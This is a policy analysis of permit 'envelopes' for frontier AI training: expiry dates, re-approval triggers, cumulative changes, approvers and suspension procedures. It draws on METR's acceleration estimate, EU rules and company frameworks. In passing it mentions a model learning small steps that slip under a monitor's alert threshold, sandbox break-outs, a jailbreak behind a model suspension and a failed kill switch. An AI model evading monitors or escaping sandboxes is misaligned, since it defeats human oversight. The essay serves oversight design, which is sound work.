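The finding calls for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of it. The study covers only one company. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate practical improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but adds that it is hard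 to say exactly how much.

If the central estimate is right, a permit should be much shorter. An approver who would have accepted 12 months of progress at the old rate should now allow about:

*12 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months*

With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the period would be four to about nine months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a developer would finish at least nine models during a 12-month permit, and each could help with the research for the next.

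Approvers would have trouble predicting the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Company reports can fall behind too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. An approver who relied on that report to set an expiry date would probably have set it too late.

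Tracking benchmark scores during the permit would help reveal faster progress, but only after a delay. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the rate of progress became detectable after two to three months under realistic conditions. Three months is a quarter of a 12-month permit and half of a six-month one. Their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. An approver could reasonably use it the same way, since checking a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a real change.

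Public scores would extend the delay because they leave out unreleased models. An earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's figure rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. An approver should therefore require benchmark scores for every large model the developer trains, including any it does not plan to release.

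METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months from limits in methods, compute or data, though it was not confident in this conclusion. Companies can still choose to slow down. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its latest model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A fixed expiry date could discourage such delays, since six weeks is more than a tenth of a 12-month permit and almost a quarter of a six-month one.

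## Which changes should require a new approval?

An expiry date brings the developer back to the approver on a fixed day, while a re-approval trigger does so when something specified changes. Once the developer makes the change, or learns of it, the old approval no longer covers its training runs. Triggers are hard to write because they need to catch changes that make a model more dangerous without stopping work for every software update. The FDA, the NRC and the EU have rules for this, and AI companies have written their own.

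### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

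Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation (quoted in Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, 2025). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The exception resembles the FDA's plan for medical devices and is the closest thing in the Act to a pre-approved envelope.

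Frontier developers would have trouble using such a clause. To describe a change in advance, a developer would need to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues say they know of no technique for predicting this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. They also point out that the part of the definition about intended purpose doesn't apply to a general-purpose model, because it has none.

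*Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory text, covers any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition covers only changes that *do* affect it. A training permit should use "may". If the developer needed approval only for changes that made the model more dangerous, it would have to train the model to find out whether it needed approval.

No regulator has much experience with the definition yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. CERRE also notes that the Act generally exempts research and development before a system or model goes on the market, so these rules would not govern a training run.

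CERRE's examples show how hard the definition is to apply. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether only retraining the system on the past year's applications would count, or whether the supplier replacing its language model with a newer one would. The answer depends partly on how broadly the provider described future changes in its first assessment. A developer applying for an envelope would therefore also have a reason to describe its future changes as broadly as possible.

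### The one-third guideline

For general-purpose models, the EU considers modifications mainly to decide which company is responsible. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

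The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore catch smaller changes to large models than to small ones. The Commission expects that a modification using more than one third of the original model's training compute would change the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. The guideline is not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to reach the threshold.

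If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fallback threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, this is a third of the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. Suppose another company adds 6×10^24 FLOP of RL to the pretrained model in the worked example, which used 2.4×10^25. The RL is less than a third of the original compute (8×10^24), so the company would not become a provider. If the developer had kept its compute secret and the company could not estimate it, the same RL would be well above the fallback threshold, and the company would become a provider.

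The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything that developer does after the large pretraining run starts as work on the same model. The developer must keep assessing a systemic-risk model throughout the model's life, but even tripling its training compute would not make it a new model. The guideline therefore determines who has to do the paperwork, and an approver should not read it as evidence that changes below the one-third threshold are safe.

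Pacchiardi and colleagues think compute could serve as a proxy for a change in behaviour only after experiments have shown how the two are related for each common training method. For example, low-rank adaptation trains only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute than adjusting the whole model. Adding a skill to a model is also much harder than removing one, so the same compute can have very different effects.

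### Triggers based on changed risk

EU law has a rule that works much like a re-approval trigger for frontier models. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It advises developers to support their argument with details such as the model's architecture, training methods, data processing and expected use of tools, so a change in any of these could reopen the decision.

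The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also concentrates on risk. Signatories write a report on each covered model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the code. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it will reassess them and update the report as appropriate. This might happen because:

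- further post-training has materially changed what the model can do;
- new uses, or new connections to OpenAI's systems, have materially increased the risk;
- a serious incident has occurred.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

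The framework covers changes that a compute figure would not reflect, such as new tools. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for doing so. An approver should require such a list with every application, so that both sides know in advance what to watch for.

But OpenAI itself decides whether a change is material. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed to the public and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so it would not usually cover a model still in training. OpenAI (2026) published this framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, and still bases its own safety decisions on its separate Preparedness Framework.

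### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 specified when or how often the developer would test its models. Anthropic's rule at the time was unusually concrete. It required a new full assessment if effective compute had risen at least fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out ability had accumulated since that assessment.

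If the developer keeps training compute constant and improves its methods sixfold a year, the central estimate for the most capable models, effective compute would take about nine months to rise fourfold. The example envelope's six-month rule would therefore apply first. At the 30-fold rate calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic, effective compute would rise fourfold in about five months, so the fourfold limit would catch this faster progress before the six-month rule applied. The six-month rule is still needed so that slow progress is examined too.

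The rule sensibly did not let a model that had passed only a quick check become the new baseline, so a series of small improvements would eventually lead to a full assessment. But it relied on effective compute, which is hard to measure, especially when progress comes from RL or better data.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular risk reports. These can cover models, safeguards and the pace of research together, which the fourfold rule could not. But they involve more judgement, and METR found that the public August report understated the acceleration. An approver could ask for such reports and still keep a numerical trigger that the developer can't avoid through interpretation.

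### Four designs and five changes

Drawing on these rules, an approver could base a re-approval trigger on a fixed list of allowed changes, a compute ratio, a test of whether the risk has changed, or an expiry date.

To compare them, suppose the pretrained model from the worked example has passed its tests. The fixed list allows RL on ordinary programming tasks, adjustments to training settings, and replacement of broken chips with identical ones. The compute ratio is one third, the Commission's figure, applied here to the developer itself. Under the risk test, the developer needs approval if a change might bring a model closer to a capability limit or undermine a reason in the safety case. The permit expires after 12 months.

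| Change | Fixed list | Compute ratio | Risk test | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^24 FLOP of extra RL | Only if it adds new kinds of task | No, 25% of the original | Yes, if ability might rise or behaviour worsen | Not before month 12 |
| A method that doubles efficiency | Yes, unless a broad entry covers it | No, same FLOP | Yes, if the developer forecasts the effect | Not before month 12 |
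| Distilled data from a stronger model | Yes, if the list covers data | No, about 7% of the original | Yes, if tests cover what the data teach | Not before month 12 |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | Yes | No extra FLOP | Only if the test covers safeguards | Not before month 12 |
| New tools for a finished model | No, if the list covers only training | No extra FLOP | Yes, if testing continues after training | Not before month 12 |

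The compute ratio would not require a new approval for any of the five changes. The distilled data in the table, for example, are a trillion tokens from a stronger model of the same size. Generating them takes 4×10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2×10^24, together only 7% of the original compute. To reach the ratio's threshold, the developer would have to add more than 8×10^24 FLOP. That would take the total above 3.2×10^25, which exceeds the envelope's own compute limit, so for this model the ratio could never require a new approval before that limit did. Anthropic's fourfold rule would also miss a method that only doubled efficiency.

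The fixed list and the risk test differ most on chips and tools. The list would require a new approval for new chips, although Pacchiardi and colleagues note that these can't change a model's behaviour if its outputs stay the same. It would allow new tools without approval, even though they can make a finished model more dangerous.

The list is partly right about the chips, though, because faster training makes a slow response to an alert more harmful. A risk test would catch this only if it covered the safeguards as well as the model.

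An inspector can compare a planned run with a list before it starts, whereas a risk test needs a forecast or results from training. Developers can use small models to forecast the effect of a more efficient pretraining method, but the effect of extra RL is much harder to predict. For extra RL, the approver could let training start under close monitoring and require the developer to stop if it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a capability limit.

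The expiry date can take up to a year to catch a change, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the change. However, expiry only bars the developer from starting new runs. Its finished models stay in use, and people can keep giving them new tools.

### Many small changes

A developer can greatly increase a model's training compute through small steps that each stay below the threshold for new approval. Suppose it starts with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP and repeatedly adds 30% to the total. Each step is below a threshold of one third of the total so far, but after 12 steps the model has used 2.3×10^25 FLOP, about 23 times the original amount. If the permit instead compared the total with the original model, the second step would require approval, because it would bring the increase to 69%.

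The same thing can happen with better methods. Suppose the example model has a log-perplexity of 0.88 and the developer doubles the efficiency of its training three times. The Chinchilla formula predicts these falls in loss for new models trained with the same amount of compute:

| Model | Effective compute | Log-perplexity | Fall from previous model | Fall from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
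| Original | 1× | 0.880 | | |
| After the first doubling | 2× | 0.866 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| After the second | 4× | 0.854 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| After the third | 8× | 0.843 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

The formula comes from different text, so the figures are only illustrative. If the permit required new approval for a fall of 0.02 from the previous model, none of the three improvements would trigger it, and the third would take the model below the floor of 0.85. If the permit instead required approval for a fall of 0.02 from the original model, the developer would have to seek it after the second improvement, while the model was still above the floor. The fourfold rule would also apply at that point.

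Log-perplexity is a single number, but a model can improve in several ways at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring it on four broad abilities before and after a change, then adding up the absolute differences. In an invented example, three updates each raise a different score by 0.4, and the developer needs approval once the total difference reaches 1. Each update passes alone, but together they make a difference of 1.2. An ordinary straight-line distance would be only 0.69:

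*√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69*

Simple addition is therefore better at catching changes spread over several abilities. Its drawbacks for a permit are that it counts a fall in ability as much as a rise, and that a large improvement in one narrow skill may hardly change the broad scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer broad scores because they want to know when a model has become a different model overall. An approver worried about hacking would need a separate hacking score and should count only increases in it.

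A small change to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm during recovery. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The second system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its supplier tested it with the old estimates.

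Something similar could happen in training. Suppose the developer improves the software that scores RL attempts and separately changes the threshold at which its monitor raises an alert. Each change might pass its own test, but the new scoring might encourage the model to take many small steps that no longer trigger an alert. The developer would have to test both changes together to find this problem.

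CERRE proposes checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It presents this as an option for the Commission and warns that the check would add to companies' work. The case for such a check is stronger in frontier training, because developers constantly improve their methods and cannot predict exactly how the improvements will combine.

### The cost of asking too often

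If almost every change required a new approval, an envelope would lose its main advantage. Suppose the developer needed ten new approvals during its 12-month permit and training stopped for two weeks each time. The cluster would be idle for 140 days, and the developer could complete five full-size runs instead of eight.

Developers might also avoid useful changes. CERRE warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. The concern is reasonable, though companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, might benefit from a narrow definition. If replacing a faulty monitor required two weeks of review, a developer might keep using the faulty one. A permit should let the developer install urgent security fixes immediately and report them afterwards.

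Not every review needs to be a full reassessment. The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, does not require a company to repeat tests on parts of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If the developer replaced its chips, the approver could ask for new tests of the alerts and the network isolation but accept the old biology results. A new kind of RL task would require new capability tests but not another inspection of the building.

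If reviewers receive 200 notices a year and only four matter, they may start to approve them without much thought. A short list of harmless changes that need no notice would reduce the number they receive, provided each entry is narrow enough that a developer can't fit a new training method into it.

### A combined trigger

The comparison supports using all four designs for different jobs. The list would settle routine changes, and the risk test would decide whether other changes needed approval. A rise in effective compute would prompt the developer to run the risk test. The expiry date would limit how long an unnoticed change could matter. For the example envelope, the wording (again invented) could be:

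> The developer may make listed changes without notice. Before any other change to its training methods, data, chips, safeguards or oversight staff, or to the tools it gives a model, the developer must assess the combined effect of all changes since the approver's last full review. It must also make this assessment every three months and whenever effective compute has doubled since that review. It needs a new approval if it cannot rule out that these changes have used up more than half of any safety margin or invalidated a reason in the safety case. It may make urgent security fixes at once, but must report them within two days. The permit expires after six months.

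In the log-perplexity example, the original model is 0.03 above the floor. The first doubling in efficiency would use up 0.014 of that margin, just under half. The developer would have to do the assessment but could continue if the other margins were sound. The second doubling would bring the total used to 0.026, and the developer would need a new approval before training the next model.

Extra reinforcement learning or distilled data would lead to capability tests, even though both use little compute. New chips would usually need only a short review of the safeguards. The wording includes oversight staff because CERRE lists changes in human oversight among those that can alter a system's risk. A developer that halved the number of people who answer urgent alerts would weaken its safety case without changing any hardware or software.

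The shorter expiry period is based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The three-month check and the rule about half the margin have no comparable evidence behind them. An approver would have to choose figures like these cautiously and adjust them with experience.

Even this combination would miss some important changes. The developer assesses each change first and has a commercial reason to conclude that the margin is still sufficient. Inspectors could check a sample of those assessments, but they would have to notice when a developer had described a new method as a routine adjustment. Margins are also known only for abilities that somebody measures, so a model could gain an unexpected skill while every recorded margin looked sufficient.

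Tools made by other people are the largest gap. The developer can test the tools it supplies, but it may not hear about software that outsiders build for a released model. It could regularly test released models with the best tools available and restrict access to any model that came too close to a limit. But if it had published a model's parameters, it could no longer restrict access, and a new approval would come too late to affect that model.

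## Who could grant, suspend or withdraw an envelope?

A requirement to seek new approval works only if somebody can refuse approval and enforce the refusal. The approver could be the developer's own board, a licensed private auditor, a national agency or an international body. At the end of 2026, only the board clearly has the power to stop a training run. Most government powers apply only once a developer offers a model to users.

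| Possible approver | Power over training | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Can stop any run | Can cancel any release |
| Auditors under California's new laws | Can assess | Can assess |
| US federal government | Voluntary accord | Export controls, as used in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Fines, but no express power to halt a run | Can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
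| UK government | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary testing |
| International body | None exists | None exists |

### The company and its auditors

A company can act faster than any outsider because it already has the evidence and controls the chips. Anthropic, for example, recently postponed pretraining its own next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

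However, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as adequate. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A board that granted its own company an envelope could rewrite the terms whenever they became expensive. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

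Private auditors would be more independent. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about them (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Other states are considering audits too. Lehane says OpenAI supports the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

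A panel of four experts advising Newsom proposed in November that future laws give California the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The panel also wants these laws to provide for independent testing at every stage, including training.

An auditor who depends on a developer for work may hesitate to refuse that developer a permit. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The panel suggests that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning the audits itself. Those measures would make auditors more useful as inspectors, but a private firm would still have no public mandate to decide how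 much risk other people should bear.

### National agencies and an international body

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer's duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, so the Commission might penalise careless training once the model reaches the European market. But it has no express power to halt a training run, and would find it hard to act against one in California.

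The White House accord calls for American developers to have internal controls and outside scrutiny, but it is voluntary. The federal testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

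Britain has more expertise but little legal authority. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases they consider unacceptable. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, which they can withdraw. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, the first time this has happened with a major model.

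On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak controls on training and no power to halt deployment. The committee of MPs wants a new regulator, separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, require independent verification of safety claims, prohibit deployment and suspend services. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would prompt a reassessment, much as certain changes require re-approval in the example envelope.

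Of the British and American proposals, this one comes closest to providing the authority an envelope needs, but its reach would be limited. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could pause a training run in Britain and keep a foreign model off the British market, but it could not stop a developer from training that model abroad.

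Only an international body could cover every developer, and governments are far from creating one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Its four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but not permission to train. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. President Trump has rejected international guardrails. China's state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to restrain Chinese AI.

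Countries could cooperate on smaller things first. According to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, Amodei's suggestions range from banning clearly dangerous uses, to testing models jointly before release, to limiting the speed of AI self-improvement. He considers a general slowdown or pause the hardest option and unlikely soon, because countries could not easily verify it. National agencies that tested models together could later recognise parts of each other's envelopes, such as the test results, while still making the final decision themselves.

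### Amodei's five principles for a law

In June 2026, Amodei called for a US agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared it with the FAA's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. On 30 November he published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for frontier developers:

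1. *Risk assessment.* A developer would assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally and when it releases one. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would have access similar to an employee's.
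4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* An agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. As Diario TI points out, he proposes no figures and would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI set the thresholds.

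The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that sets a new high in capability, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for security and safety research once it judges internal use safe.

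The effect depends on how quickly a developer can train. A full-size run on the example cluster takes 43 days, so the cluster could produce about eight generations a year if each model helped build the next as soon as it was ready. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about six, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to about three. The developer could still avoid idle chips by starting the next run immediately with help from an older model.

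The words "much more capable" would let a developer avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the law compared each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the proposed wait too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically (reported in Common Dreams, 2026).

Amodei's outline does not include advance approval for a class of runs, but an envelope could fit within it. The agency could accept one risk assessment for several similar runs and keep its power to block any of them. It could also use the waiting period to check whether the latest model had used up the permit's safety margins.

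The British committee's division of responsibilities would suit this arrangement. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This suggests that a national agency should approve the envelope and licensed auditors should inspect the developer's work. The developer's board would keep its duty to stop a run without waiting for an order.

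### Objections to giving an agency this power

One objection is that incumbents would capture the system. Large developers have records of earlier training runs, expert staff and lobbyists, so they would get permits more easily and could influence the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. His criticism is a good reason to judge companies by the legal text they support rather than by their essays.

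Lehane argues that federal rules should cover only the few laboratories at the frontier and exempt startups. That would help small developers, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. In the example, the three smaller runs that support a full-size run add almost half to the compute it needs. An approver could help newcomers by publishing its criteria and letting them test smaller models on public computing facilities. Companies that had already done these runs would still have a cost advantage.

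Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to agreements between companies than to an envelope. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" and warned that the request could look like "moat digging". If an agency sets the limits and each developer applies separately, the companies don't need to agree with one another on anything. They would still need legal advice before negotiating common limits of the kind OpenAI has proposed.

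Foreign competitors might also continue while domestic developers waited. WSOC-TV reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. Amodei would therefore combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection of model parameters. The National reports that he supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act for this purpose. Such controls could slow competitors but probably not stop them. An envelope would delay developers less than separate licences for every run, which matters most when their lead is small.

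Slow agencies are a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the proposed US framework relies on evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will probably take several years to develop. An agency that cannot assess one model reliably should not approve eight in advance. If an agency missed a deadline, the developer should not receive approval by default, because the agency would be most likely to fall behind when models were changing fastest.

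Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that even a well-staffed agency could do the job. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case rules could give risky development "a stamp of approval". An envelope increases this risk because it approves models that do not yet exist. thezvi raises a related concern that a developer can complete reports and tests without changing anything it does.

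The best response is to limit the legal protection that approval gives. Amodei says that compliance with AI law should not protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. Likewise, a developer should not be able to defend itself in court merely by showing that it stayed below the envelope's limit of 3×10^25 FLOP. Liability would encourage the developer to act on dangers that the approver had missed, though it would do little good after a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

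Rather than leave that decision to a permit, Casar and Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough if the industry is heading for a cliff. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

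A permanent ban could set an outer limit that no approver could waive, with envelopes covering some of the training below it. But developers would need to know in advance which runs might cross that limit, and forecasts of new abilities are poor. If an approver cannot show that a run will stay clear of a catastrophic capability, Casar and Sanders have the stronger argument about that run. The temporary pause in their bill would allow no envelopes for advanced development.

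### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has already withdrawn frontier models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for every customer. Two days before the order, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests that went further than Trump's executive order on AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

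Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent cause of Fable 5's disappearance was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which officials feared would expose the model's hacking abilities. The government had not set a threshold for danger or carried out formal testing. Transformer argues that this created an arbitrary licensing system, and that the government's motives were hard to judge because of its poor relations with Anthropic.

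The order concerned access to finished models. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have interrupted internal research even though no rule mentioned training. An official told Axios that the models would stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, a condition Anthropic could do nothing to meet.

An envelope for training would not have prevented this suspension, because the suspected failure was in the safeguards around released models. But it might have caused the dispute to happen earlier. Under the example permit, Anthropic would have had to stop training once it could no longer rule out High cyber capability, before any customer depended on the models. The agency would also have had test results from several stages of training to help it judge how serious the jailbreak was.

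Written rules about suspension would have helped more, but even these would have been of limited use if the government could still impose export controls whenever it wanted to act faster. The law that created envelopes would have to require officials to follow its procedure, except in a defined emergency.

### What a suspension procedure needs

The grounds for suspension or withdrawal should match the permit's terms: an exceeded limit, false information, a forbidden capability that the developer cannot rule out, or evidence that undermines the safety case. An agency should not have to prove that harm has occurred, but it does need to identify which runs are affected. For example, if someone finds a flaw in the sandbox used for RL, the agency could stop RL and let a separate pretraining run continue without access to tools.

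The agency also has to hear about problems quickly. California's panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. At its expected speed, the example cluster performs about 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, a third of the permitted total for a model, and about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, or 5% of that total, in 48 hours.

A suspension order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. Fladgate reports that an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it manually. The California panel would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. An approver should ask for that demonstration before granting the envelope and again later, without warning.

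To stop a run without losing the work, the developer can cut off the model's tools, save a checkpoint and resume from it later. It should keep the checkpoint, because investigators may need it, but should not use the model for ordinary research in the meantime. The example cluster would still miss almost 10^25 FLOP of training during a 14-day stop, so the developer needs a prompt decision.

The British committee says that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. An independent tribunal with technical advisers could hear appeals, examine trade secrets in private and publish its main reasons. An order under appeal should stay in force until the tribunal decides, because otherwise a developer could finish a dangerous run before the decision.

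For the example envelope, these rules could read (again, invented wording):

> The agency may suspend any run if the developer breaches this permit, cannot rule out a forbidden capability, or can no longer support a reason in its safety case. The order must state the ground, the runs it covers and the conditions for restart. Within one hour, the developer must disconnect the model's tools, save a checkpoint and stop training. It may then use the model only for tests that the agency approves. Officials who did not issue the order must review it within 14 days. A tribunal must decide any appeal within 30 days. After 90 days, the agency must lift the order or withdraw the permit.

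The deadlines are judgements and would need testing in practice. If the 14-day review is late, an order about missing paperwork could reasonably lapse, but an order about an escape or a dangerous capability should remain in force. The restart conditions should be things the developer can do, such as repairing the sandbox and passing a new break-out test. The agency should confirm the results before training resumes, as the NRC does after a reactor exceeds a safety limit.

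Withdrawal would be appropriate after deliberate deception or repeated breaches, or when nobody can repair the safety case. The developer would then have to apply again from the beginning. Withdrawing a training permit would not affect finished models, so the agency would need separate powers over their internal use and release.
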